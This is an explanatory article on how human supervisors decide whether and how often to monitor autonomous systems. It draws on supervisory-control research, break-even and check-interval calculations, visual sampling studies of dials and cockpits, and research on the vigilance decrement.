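# How human supervisors decide whether to keep monitoring an autonomous system

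## What it means to monitor an autonomous system

An autonomous system, such as a delivery robot, an autopilot, or a software agent that writes and tests code, carries out a task without step-by-step direction from a person. A human supervisor is still responsible for the result and can watch the system and step in. Monitoring means gathering information about what the system is doing, or is about to do, in order to catch a failure. It takes time and effort that could go into other work, so the supervisor has to keep deciding whether it is a good use of the next few minutes.

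In *To Monitor Or Not*, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) had 32 engineering graduate students play a game about supervising a delivery robot. Each played a robotics student responsible for the robot for one hour, who could either watch it or grade exam papers for pay. The robot had to bring an employee coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. It could make two trips, which was slow but safe, or carry both on one tray, which was faster but might spill coffee on the parcel. If the student watched too little, the robot used the single tray. In the first of five rounds, 18 of the 32 watched long enough to ensure that the robot made two trips, giving up grading income to do so. Nine graded for longer but ended up with less money because the delivery failed.

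People already do a version of this job outside the laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Delivery robots have his old job* (2026), Serve Robotics operates 2,000 delivery robots in 20 cities and pays field staff to check, charge and rescue them because they regularly get stuck.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, where a manager gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. In the strict sense, the computer must also close the control loop itself by sensing the effects of its actions and correcting them without waiting for the supervisor.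 For example, a robot may steer around a chair that the supervisor never learns was there.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened. The steps repeat at different speeds. The supervisor alternates quickly between looking and making small adjustments, takes longer to give new instructions after an intervention, and changes plans more slowly still, based on experience. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening, which separates noticing that a robot has stopped from working out why.

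Monitoring takes up much of this cycle because, as the chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* explains, supervisors have to estimate the system's state before they can decide whether to step in. As control systems improve, the job involves less acting and more estimating.

### Monitoring, intervening, relying and trusting

Intervention means stopping, correcting or taking over from the system after monitoring has shown a problem. Sources differ somewhat on where monitoring ends and intervention begins. Sheridan and Hennessy count small changes to a controller's settings as monitoring, whereas Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define monitoring as observing behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, and intervention as the action that follows when the observation reveals a risk. The second usage is clearer because either activity can fail while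 the other works. Someone with a good view of the robot can't prevent a coffee spill if the stop button is broken, and a working button doesn't help if they are too absorbed in exam papers to notice the problem. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the ability to intervene as a condition of useful oversight, because someone who can only observe cannot reduce a risk.

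Relying on a system means using its output in place of one's own work or judgement. The department relies on the robot when nobody else fetches the coffee. People who rely on a system often monitor it little, but a person can also check a system closely and not rely on it at all. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a study in which operators performed worse when they had a computer to help them. They still made the decisions themselves, and they had to check the computer as well.

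Trust is the supervisor's expectation that the system will do its task well when they depend on it. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Because trust is a state of mind, evidence is needed to show how it is related to what supervisors do, including how much they monitor and rely on the system. Sheridan and Hennessy expected an operator who lacks trust to spend much more time checking low-level functions, even when the system warrants more trust. Their prediction seems reasonable for an operator who has the time.

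A supervisor's trust in an autonomous system does not determine whether she monitors it. A dispatcher who saw a robot ruin a parcel last week may distrust it but still send it out because an employee is waiting for coffee. If she also has a queue of callers and no colleague to take them, she may not look at the robot again until it returns. An observer who recorded only where she looked would wrongly conclude that she had great confidence in it. A pilot, meanwhile, may think highly of an autopilot and still scan the instruments because the airline's procedures require it. *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) treats trust and monitoring as separate variables and estimates how likely a person is to monitor at a given level of trust.

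### Forms of monitoring

A supervisor can check an autonomous system before, while or after it acts, and can do so continuously or occasionally. These choices determine which failures she can catch.

Checking a plan before it runs is often the least demanding form of monitoring. In the delivery example, the plan shows that coffee and parcel will share a tray, and the supervisor can refuse it before the robot moves. Sengupta and colleagues roughly estimate the burden on the supervisor at 0.95 units for reading the safe plan and 8 for watching the whole delivery. An unsafe plan adds 0.95 units of inconvenience if she rejects it at the planning stage, and 8 if she has to stop the robot on its way. These figures are assumptions based on the planning software's running time and the length of the corridor, but the ordering is plausible for many tasks. An unsafe delivery that nobody watches carries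 a penalty of 20. A plan check cannot catch problems absent from the plan, such as a wet floor or a failing wheel. It also depends on the system following the plan it shows, which the researchers assume the robot always does.

Continuous watching also covers execution, including faults nobody foresaw. A supervisor who follows the robot on camera can see the tray tilt and may have a second or two to act. This form of monitoring takes the most effort, and it works only while the supervisor stays attentive. The supervisor also cannot see a planning error on camera before it affects the robot's movements.

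Checking a robot periodically takes less attention than watching it continuously, but it mostly catches failures that last. A supervisor who glances at the robot every ten minutes is certain to find it if it stays stuck in a doorway for half an hour. If a fault starts at a random moment and lasts two minutes, she has only a one in five chance of seeing it, and she will almost certainly miss the second in which the robot spills something. An alarm can tell her when to look instead, but only if the designer foresaw that kind of failure and provided a sensor for it.

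Some systems stop and ask permission before each significant action. This lets a supervisor block a harmful action before it has any effect, provided the request describes what matters about the action. She is more likely to miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. For example, picking up a coffee and picking up a parcel are each harmless, so to notice a problem with doing both, she has to remember the first request when she considers the second. Frequent requests also interrupt her other work, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the task.

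A supervisor who reviews only finished work leaves the system alone until it is done. This can be soon enough for software, since a reviewer can reject the code before anyone uses it, but it is too late to save a soaked parcel. Reviewing results also misses mistakes that happened to cause no harm. If the robot carried both items on one tray and didn't spill, the parcel arrives dry and the delivery is recorded as a success. But review can reveal patterns that no single task shows. A radiologist could check every AI-generated report with perfect care and still miss a drift in the model's accuracy. Gaube and colleagues call correcting a single report like this real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which developers follow a model's performance over many tasks and may find that its accuracy is drifting or that its decisions treat some groups worse than others.

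### How researchers observe monitoring

Monitoring happens partly in the supervisor's head, so researchers have to infer it. Gaube and colleagues describe it as a signal detection task, in which the supervisor looks for evidence of trouble among other information. The evidence has to be available, and the supervisor has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Each of the usual measures captures some part of this sequence.

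Eye tracking records how often and for how long a person looks at the part of a display that shows the system's work. It comes closest to observing attention directly, but Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a pilot may look directly at an indication without becoming aware of what it shows, and may be aware of information without having looked directly at it. In the driving experiment *Adaptive automation*, the tracker also sometimes lost the driver's eyes, more with some drivers than others. More elaborate analysis may recover some of the information that simple counts of looks leave out. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports different eye-movement patterns for giving up on a supervisory task and for becoming less vigilant at it.

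The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes gaze as a measure of trust, on the reasoning that people who look more often at an automated process trust it less. This measure may be useful where a questionnaire would interrupt the task. But an experiment that uses it cannot show that trust reduces looking, because the measure is based on that assumption. It would also classify the dispatcher with the queue of callers as trusting the system.

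When a supervisor has to open a camera feed or log file to see it, software can record each time she does. The record shows which information she sought and when, but not whether she read it. It also doesn't capture what she hears or what she sees on displays that are always visible.

Experimenters can also insert failures and measure how many of them supervisors catch, and how quickly. This measures the outcome that ultimately matters, and studies of complacency (roughly, monitoring less than a standard requires and missing failures as a result) have relied on it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have often treated a missed failure, or an unacceptably slow response, as the sign of complacency. But detection doesn't reliably show how closely someone was monitoring, because an attentive supervisor can overlook a subtle fault and a careless one can happen to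 look up at the right moment. Real failures are also rare, so an experiment with a realistic failure rate yields few observations per person, and raising the rate changes the supervisor's job.

The remaining measure is the choice between watching and a second task. It is the only one that shows what supervisors give up to watch, because every minute on the robot is a minute without grading. However, the result depends on how attractive the second task is. In *Adaptive automation*, drivers received a score for the second task and no active penalty for drifting out of lane, so they may have given that task more attention than they would on a real road. In the delivery study, participants only stated how they would divide an hour, and most finished all five rounds within five minutes. Their answers are good evidence of how people weigh watching against pay, but they don't show whether someone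 who chose forty minutes of watching would stay attentive throughout.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued that the usual division of labour between people and automatic systems gives people work they are badly placed to do.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, whether or not people do them well. Those tasks are monitoring the system until something abnormal happens and then taking over.

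Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also find it harder to recall how the process behaves when they rarely use that knowledge. They need to know what the plant is doing when they take over, and learning this takes time. People who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to do it, but in an emergency there is no time. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions, so an operator whose skills have faded needs more skill than average.

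Bainbridge's premise is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens (the vigilance decrement). The obvious remedies recreate the problem. An alarm can replace the operator's watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. If management requires the operator to keep a log, she may write down the numbers "without noticing what they are".

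Even an alert operator cannot check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the computer to decide faster than a person, by more exact criteria and with more factors in view. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is unclear why it should be adequate for evaluating them. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" and concludes that automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone actively controlling the process could do. The most successful systems, which need a person least often, may therefore require the greatest investment in training.

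Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and reports no experiment of its own, and its premises do not apply equally to all systems. Operators lose skill only if they rarely intervene, and Bainbridge notes that frequent alarms would keep them in practice. Serve's field staff routinely rescue stuck robots, so they are unlikely to forget how. The premise about attention applies most strongly to quiet systems that seldom fail, and experiments can measure how quickly attention declines.

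Bainbridge's claim that a person cannot check a better decision-maker is the most open to dispute. It assumes that checking a decision is about as hard as making it, but checking is often much easier. The planning software in the delivery study produced the safe plan in about a fifth of a second, faster than any supervisor could, yet anyone can see that a full cup and a cardboard parcel should not share a tray. Sterz and colleagues find the evidence on human oversight mixed, but they cite cases in which operators identified the errors of automated systems. The claim is strongest when people cannot distinguish a bad decision from a good one until they see its consequences.

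## When watching is worth its cost

Even a supervisor who can easily tell bad decisions from good ones has to decide whether looking for bad ones is worth her time. That depends on how often the system fails, how bad a failure would be, how likely she is to catch it, and what she gives up to look. For a single task, a short calculation combines these factors. The calculation is longer for systems that run repeatedly or continuously, because she also learns something about later runs by looking, and because a fault may last until somebody finds it. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared such calculations with where people actually look, first with dials and cockpits and more recently with cars.

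### The break-even rule

Suppose a system is about to carry out one task and will fail with probability p. A failure that nobody stops costs L, so a supervisor who does not watch has an expected loss of p × L. If she watches, she pays the monitoring cost c whatever happens. When the system fails, she notices in time with detection probability d and pays only the cost of intervening, I. Otherwise she still loses L. Her expected cost is therefore

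c + p × [d × I + (1 − d) × L].

Subtracting this from p × L gives the net gain from watching, which is p × d × (L − I) − c. She should watch if

p × d × (L − I) > c.

The break-even failure rate is the value of p at which the two sides are equal, c / [d × (L − I)].

For example, a supervisor might be deciding whether to watch a software agent that updates a company's customer records. A faulty update costs 10,000 dollars, stopping one costs 500, and watching the agent takes 20 dollars' worth of her time. If she catches 80% of failures, d × (L − I) is 0.8 × 9,500, or 7,600, and the break-even failure rate is 20 / 7,600, about 1 in 380. If she catches only 20%, the break-even rate rises to about 1 in 95.

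Supervisors who are worse at detecting failures therefore have less reason to watch. If the agent fails once in 200 updates, the first supervisor gains $18 per update by watching and the second loses $10.50. An employer who orders the second supervisor to watch anyway wastes her time, and would do better to give her a clearer display that raises her detection probability to 0.8.

The same arithmetic applies to watching more closely. If spending another 20 dollars per update raises the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.9, it prevents an additional tenth of failures, so it is worthwhile only if the agent fails more than about once in 48 updates. False alarms also add to the cost of watching. If a supervisor wrongly stops one in a hundred good updates, at 500 dollars each, watching costs about 5 dollars more per update, and the break-even failure rate rises from 1 in 380 to about 1 in 304.

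Supervisors can also use the rule to choose between forms of monitoring. With the costs that Sengupta and colleagues assumed for the delivery robot, and a supervisor who never misses an unsafe plan, reading the plan is worthwhile if more than about 1 plan in 20 is unsafe. Watching the whole trip is worthwhile only if more than two in three are unsafe, and few people would send out a robot that made so many unsafe plans.

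*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) described an early form of the rule for someone who has to notice when an instrument reading goes out of bounds. The observer looks when the chance that the reading is out of bounds exceeds a threshold. The burden of looking and the harm of missing an out-of-bounds reading together determine that threshold. Since the chance usually grows with the time since the last look, the rule also determines when to look again.

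### Watching in order to learn

The break-even rule treats each task separately, so it leaves out what the supervisor learns. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new system is faulty. A faulty system fails on half its runs, and a sound one never fails. An unstopped failure costs 100, and watching a run costs 1.5. A supervisor who watches a run always sees a failure and can stop it at no extra cost. Failures on unwatched runs stay hidden, as they might if the system were quietly corrupting old files.

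The chance of a failure on the first run is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. If the system will run only once, watching saves 1.0 on average and costs 1.5, so she should do something else.

If the system will run 100 times, the supervisor's first look still has a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but the discovery is worth far more because she will then watch the other 99 runs. Each of those looks saves 50 on average and costs 1.5, a gain of 48.5. The discovery is therefore worth about 4,800, and a 1% chance of it is worth about 48. Adding the 1.0 saved on the first run and subtracting the 1.5 cost of the first look leaves her about 47.5 better off than if she had never looked.

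Her best plan, though, is to watch the first five of the 100 runs and stop if they all go well. Each clean run roughly halves the probability that the system is faulty, so the value of watching the next one also falls. Before subtracting the cost, watching the first run is worth about 49, the second 24.5 and the third 12. Watching the sixth is worth 1.48, just less than it costs. A faulty system has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five runs, so the risk that she leaves a faulty system unwatched is about 1 in 1,600.

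This result depends on failures staying hidden. If an unwatched failure were discovered soon afterwards, the supervisor would learn about the fault anyway, after one failure. Watching the first run would then save only 1.0, less than the 1.5 it takes to watch. Early watching is therefore most valuable for a system that will run many times and whose failures would otherwise go unnoticed. In practice the supervisor isn't given the 2% and the one-half, so she has to estimate failure rates from whatever runs she knows about.

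### How often to check

The supervisor of a system that runs continuously has to decide how long to wait between checks. Suppose that a fault, such as a robot getting stuck in a doorway, lasts until she finds it. Each check costs k, faults start at a rate of λ per hour, and each fault does h worth of harm per hour.

If she checks every T hours, she spends k/T per hour on checking. A fault that starts at a random moment between two checks lasts T/2 hours on average and does hT/2 worth of harm. With λ faults per hour, the total cost per hour is

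k/T + λhT/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −k/T² + λh/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2k / (λh)).

If a check costs 2 units, a fault starts on average once every 100 hours, and an undiscovered fault costs 400 units an hour, the best interval between checks is one hour. The supervisor then spends 2 units an hour on checks and loses an average of 2 units an hour to faults. The exact interval matters little, since checking every half hour or every two hours raises the total only from 4 units an hour to 5.

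If the system becomes four times as reliable, the best interval between checks doubles to two hours. She still never stops checking completely, because an undetected fault would keep doing harm indefinitely. Under the single-task rule, by contrast, a small improvement can push the failure rate below break-even and remove the reason to watch.

Poor detection can also be a reason to check more often. Suppose she notices an existing fault at only half of her checks. The average fault then lasts one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. Her best interval falls from 60 minutes to about 35, and the total cost rises from 4 an hour to about 6.9. More frequent checks help because a fault she misses is still there next time, but only if she has a fresh chance of noticing it at each check. If the display doesn't show the fault at all, extra checks are useless.

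### Senders and the dials

The interval formula assumes that faults start without warning, but on many instruments the pointer drifts towards a limit before crossing it. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, noted that the eyes can fixate on only one place at a time, so a person with several instruments has to look at them in turn. He used the sampling theorem from communications engineering to work out how often. Under this theorem, reconstructing a signal with no component faster than W cycles per second (its bandwidth) requires at least 2W samples per second. If a pointer's fastest full swing back and forth takes four seconds, the observer must look at it at least every two seconds.

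In a test of the theory, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that they looked at a dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, with a correlation of 0.98. The theory had predicted 2W.

The agreement was worse when five high-school students watched six dials. They looked at each dial about 0.18 + 0.61W times per second, which works out to 0.20 looks per second at the slowest dial, where the theory required 0.06, and 0.47 at the fastest, where it required 0.96. Senders thought the students might have been forgetting the slow dials and looking at them again, which left less time for the fast ones. They may also have read each pointer's speed along with its position, which halves the required number of looks, but that wouldn't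 explain why six dials should differ from four.

In earlier research, Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and treated the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. In light of Senders's results, Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked more often at the instruments with fast-moving pointers. Nobody could check this, because Fitts's team had not recorded how the pointers moved.

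Looking also takes time, which limits how many instruments one person can watch. In the 1966 report, Senders and colleagues multiplied the rate of looking by the length of a look to get the share of the observer's time that an instrument takes up. According to the theory, the four dials in the 1964 experiment need a total of 2.4 looks per second. If each look takes 0.4 seconds, they fill 96% of the observer's time, leaving room for a fifth dial only if it changes very slowly. Even when the observer has time to spare, two instruments sometimes need a look at the same moment, and the observer may miss an event on the one checked second.

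The 1966 report also acknowledged that the theory described a different task from the students'. The theory was about reconstructing the signals, while the students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit. How often they looked at each pointer was still proportional to its signal's bandwidth, because all the signals were equally strong and all the limits were equally far from the middle. To notice crossings, an observer should look again sooner after seeing a pointer near its limit than after seeing one near the middle.

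Eisma and colleagues found that people do behave this way. They showed 86 university students videos of six dials and recorded pointer and eye movements together, which the technology of the 1960s had not allowed. Averaged over time, the results closely matched those of Senders's six-dial experiments. From moment to moment, however, the students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial whose pointer was at the limit as at one whose pointer was 45 degrees away. Fast movement drew their eyes even to dials that were usually slow. The students had practised for only 20 seconds with a single dial, so they can hardly have relied on bandwidths learned in advance. They probably noticed some of the movement from the corner of the eye.

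The slope relating looks to bandwidth also depended on the dials' position. It was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the display and 0.44 in the arrangement that required the most eye movement. The students' performance is also a reason not to assume a high detection probability. Although they had nothing else to do, they pressed the key within half a second of only about half the crossings, and only 31% on the slowest dial.

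### Carbonell, Sheridan and the cost of not looking

Senders's first theory treated all dials as equally important. Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, also considered the consequences of missing something. While a pilot looks at one instrument, the others wait as if in a queue. In the model, the pilot next looks at the instrument that would be riskiest to leave unchecked.

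Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, give the calculation. For each instrument, P is the probability that the reading is beyond a dangerous limit, given the last reading and the time since then, and C is the cost if it is. The risk of leaving the instrument is

C × P / (1 − P).

Suppose an altimeter has a cost of 10 and a 5% chance of being out of bounds, while a less important instrument has a cost of 1 and a 40% chance. Multiplying cost by probability gives 0.5 for the altimeter and 0.4 for the other instrument, so the pilot would look at the altimeter. Carbonell's formula also divides by 1 − P, where P is the probability of being out of bounds. This gives 0.53 and 0.67, so the pilot would look at the other instrument instead. The division makes the risk rise steeply as P approaches 1, so the pilot eventually looks at every instrument that is likely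 to be out of bounds, even a low-cost one. P grows between looks because the aircraft may drift and the pilot's memory of the last reading fades.

In *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation*, Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968) recorded the eye movements of three pilots in a Link trainer, a ground-based flight simulator, and had a computer choose instruments by Carbonell's rule. The simulated looks correlated well with the real ones. This is good evidence that pilots weigh risks in roughly this way, but weaker evidence that they weigh them correctly, because the model needs a cost for every instrument and nobody can observe those costs directly. The 1969 report suggests inferring them from the values that best reproduce a pilot's behaviour, but then a pilot who cared too little about altitude would fit the model as well as one with better priorities.

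In a model Sheridan published in 1970, the supervisor also adjusts the system. She resets the controls after each look, using the best information available, and has to decide how long to wait before looking again. To value a look before taking it, she works out the best setting for each thing it might show and averages the payoffs. The look is worth at most the difference between that average and the payoff from the best setting she could choose without looking. The 100-run example above uses the same kind of calculation, but the choice is whether to watch later runs rather than how to set the controls.

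Eisma and colleagues note that nobody had evaluated Sheridan's model with eye tracking. A laboratory experiment, *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people's behavior with the optimal strategy in a related task. Participants had to predict a randomly varying signal and were penalized both for looking at it and for predicting it wrongly. They departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways. The good fit in the flight simulator is therefore no reason to assume that supervisors in general look as often as they should.

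### The SEEV model

In 2003, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced a model of visual attention that includes poor reasons for looking as well as good ones. SEEV stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Its usual form is

P(A) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V,

where P(A) represents how likely a person is to look at area A. S is the area's salience, or how much it stands out from its surroundings. EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it. EX is expectancy, meaning how often the person expects something to happen there, and V is the value of noticing what happens, or the cost of missing it. The small letters are weights that the analyst chooses. The result is a score, which the analyst has to compare with the scores of other areas to get an actual probability.

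Expectancy and value correspond roughly to p and L in the break-even rule. Effort belongs in that rule too, as part of the monitoring cost. Salience often doesn't, since a flashing advertisement beside a control panel attracts looks without helping the supervisor. SEEV also adds expectancy to value, whereas the break-even rule multiplies probability by loss. An important display where nothing can ever go wrong therefore gets a high score from the sum but would get zero from the product.

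The students looked less at fast dials in awkward places and more at moving pointers, which supports the effort and salience terms. But Eisma and colleagues point out that the terms are hard to separate. Fast dials are more salient, and people may also believe that they are more important. This is a problem for researchers who want to know why someone looked at a display, and for those who use the expectancy and value terms as a standard for judging operators. It matters less to a designer, who can put the instruments that should get the most attention in the centre without knowing which term most affects where people look.

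### A model of drivers

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) models a driver who is also using a touchscreen. If the car has lane-centring assistance, which steers it towards the middle of the lane, the driver is supervising an automated system, and each glance at the screen interrupts the monitoring.

The simulated driver has three parts, each trained by trial and error using numerical rewards. The driving part loses a point for every tenth of a second that the car is off the road, and also loses points for driving much too fast or too slowly. The search part looks for items on the screen, losing points for the time this takes and gaining some when it finishes. The third part chooses which of the other two uses the eyes, to maximise their combined reward, with driving rewards weighted at five times the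 researchers' basic scale.

While looking at the screen, the simulated driver has to estimate the car's position from its last look at the road, and the estimate grows less certain. During training, the researchers cut off the driving part's vision for 0.2 to 5 seconds at a time, so it learned to expect worse results when it was uncertain. The expected value of driving therefore falls during a glance at the screen. The part that controls the eyes receives only the expected values of the two tasks, and it learned to return to the road before a penalty became likely. Moving the eyes takes 0.2 seconds in each direction, so very short glances waste time.

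This produces several effects that the researchers did not program in directly. At higher speeds, the expected value of driving falls faster, so glances away from the road are shorter. Glances are also shorter on curves than on straight roads. Lane centring slows the fall in expected value, so the simulated driver looks away for longer.

The researchers adjusted the model using a driving-simulator experiment with eight conditions, which combined two speeds, two screen sizes and the presence or absence of the item people were looking for. The model reproduced the differences in average glance duration with an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. It predicted how far the car strayed from its position in the lane less accurately, with an R² of 0.53.

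Jokinen and colleagues then applied the model to real driving without readjusting it. The data came from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles and covered 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use on 7,511 trips. The model correctly predicted shorter glances at higher speeds and longer ones with lane centring, with an R² of 0.97, which is impressive given that it includes no traffic or pedestrians. However, the comparison uses average glance durations in three speed ranges with lane centring on or off, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would predict an individual glance. The predicted glances were also somewhat too long with lane centring and too short without it. Jokinen and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to real traffic, but the pattern means that the model exaggerates how much lane centring lengthens glances.

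"Optimal" in the title means only that the model's policy is best for a driver with imperfect eyesight, an imperfect sense of time and a particular view of how much safe driving matters relative to finishing a task on the screen. The researchers tuned that relative weight themselves. Drivers who fit the model are adapting sensibly to their own priorities, which may be reckless. The researchers say explicitly that multitasking at the wheel need not be rational or safe, and in one of their simulated drives the car left the road after about 12 seconds.

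### What the calculations assume

All these calculations depend on costs, and the cost of a rare failure is often a guess. In the customer-records example, a supervisor who catches 80% of failures has a break-even rate of 1 in 180 if a faulty update costs 5,000 dollars, and about 1 in 2,000 if it costs 50,000. She may still be able to decide without knowing which figure is right. If the agent fails once in 50 updates, for example, watching is worth its cost at either figure.

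The break-even failure rate also depends on who bears the costs. Suppose the supervisor bears only a tenth of the 10,000-dollar loss but the whole cost of watching and intervening. Her break-even rate is then 1 in 20, while the company's is still 1 in 380. If the agent fails once in 100 updates, the company wants her to watch, but she has good reason not to, even if she has judged the agent correctly.

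The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. In the 100-run example, the supervisor stops watching after five clean runs because she has learned enough about the system. If the developer installs an update before run 51 that has its own 2% chance of introducing the same kind of fault, her earlier observations no longer help. The first look at the new version is worth about 25 and again costs 1.5, so she should start watching again. The hourly checking interval also assumes a constant fault rate, so it would be too long for a machine that is wearing out.

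Finally, they assume that the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. A dial does, but the robot in the delivery study used the single tray if the student watched too little, so watching made an unsafe delivery less likely. A student who watched enough would have seen only safe deliveries, and could not have concluded from them that it was safe to stop watching.

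## What monitoring costs the person who does it

In the break-even rule, a single number, c, represents the whole burden of watching, and the detection probability d is fixed. For a human supervisor, c has two parts. One is the work she could have done instead, such as the grading that students gave up in the delivery study. The other is the mental effort of watching, which she spends even when she has nothing else to do.

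A supervisor's attention declines over time, so she catches fewer failures even though she is still making an effort and giving up other work. She may not realise this, since someone who misses a failure often never learns that it happened.

### The vigilance decrement

British radar operators were missing signals during the Second World War, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how detection declines over a long watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened about twelve times each half hour. Over a two-hour session, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

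Most of the fall came early, and after two hours people still caught nearly three in four. Bainbridge's claim that nobody can keep effective attention for more than about half an hour is therefore too strong for this task. A decline this size would have little effect on whether watching is worthwhile. In the customer-records example, a drop in detection probability from 84% to 72% raises the break-even failure rate only from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 342. But the supervisor would miss 28% of failures instead of 16%. If the agent fails once in 200 updates, replacing her with a rested supervisor would save about $5.70 per update.

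Attention may decline faster in some jobs. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite a review that found performance falling within 5 to 15 minutes in military, nuclear, healthcare, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. The effect sizes were often above 0.70, which they take to mean that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. This overstates the result, because the measure (partial eta squared) leaves out variation from other sources, such as lasting differences between people. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that experienced operators can sometimes compensate by using their knowledge of the situation and its procedures. Their case is strongest for long, passive tasks with rare events.

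People rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and they finish them more distressed and less engaged than they started, especially when the signals are hard to detect. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reached this conclusion in their review of the evidence, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). Researchers had once regarded such tasks as boring but undemanding.

### Why attention declines

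One theory is that monitoring uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. This fits the finding that vigilance is hard work, and it predicts that people will do worse over time even if they are strongly motivated to do well.

The other explanation is that attention drifts towards whatever seems more valuable. When nothing happens on the display for a long time, planning dinner may be more worthwhile than watching. The supervisor still has the capacity to watch but uses less of it. In a related theory, the resource-control account, the total supply of attention stays the same while the ability to keep it on the task weakens.

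Sharpe and colleagues report that motivation has a real but modest effect and does not reliably prevent the decline. Even experienced meditators, who train their attention deliberately, eventually get worse on objective tests. This counts against the simplest form of the second explanation, because if a lack of incentive were the whole problem, a good enough reason to concentrate should solve it. However, the modest effect may partly reflect modest incentives.

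Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil substantially reduce the decline but do not eliminate it. This suggests that falling alertness contributes to the decline, although neither explanation requires it to. The drugs' effect also makes a completely fixed limit on attention less plausible. Sharpe and colleagues favour a biological limit but say the evidence does not establish how strict it is.

### Disengagement and declining vigilance

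A supervisor's attention can lapse because nothing has happened for a minute or because she has been monitoring for an hour. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports an experiment in which twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. Whenever the autopilot made a large change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous change. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Long and short waits were mixed throughout the session, so the researchers could estimate the effect of waiting separately from the effect of time on task.

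People responded more slowly after longer waits, taking an estimated quarter of a second longer after 92 seconds than after 8. They also moved their eyes about 10% less often in the seconds before the change and rested them slightly longer on each spot. The researchers interpret this as disengagement, meaning that people were giving the task less attention.

As time on task increased, the number of eye movements stayed about the same, but each look became shorter. Blinks became longer and, by the end of the session, roughly 60% more frequent. The researchers take these changes as signs of declining vigilance.

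Responses were slower after long waits but faster again after a short wait later in the session, which is hard to explain by a resource running out. Giving the supervisor something to do more often might therefore prevent disengagement but would not necessarily keep her from tiring.

People's judgements did not become less accurate with time on task, and about 90% were correct overall. However, the analysis excluded the roughly 10% of changes that people did not respond to. Missed events are the main sign of a vigilance decrement, so one may still have occurred. The eye movements are not yet a practical warning system either. The best classifier correctly predicted whether the next response would be fast or slow only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

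### Mind wandering

A supervisor who disengages often starts thinking about something else. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cite estimates that people's minds are off their task between 24% and 60% of the time. They also describe a flight-simulator study by Casner and Schooler, in which pilots with nothing to do under high levels of automation tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

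One possible reason is that a reliable system gives the supervisor little cause to pay attention. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) reports a test of this at ONERA, the French aerospace research agency. Sixteen volunteers from the agency supervised an autopilot steering a drone around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of its manoeuvres in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, the volunteers filled in a questionnaire on what they had been thinking about and how much they trusted the system.

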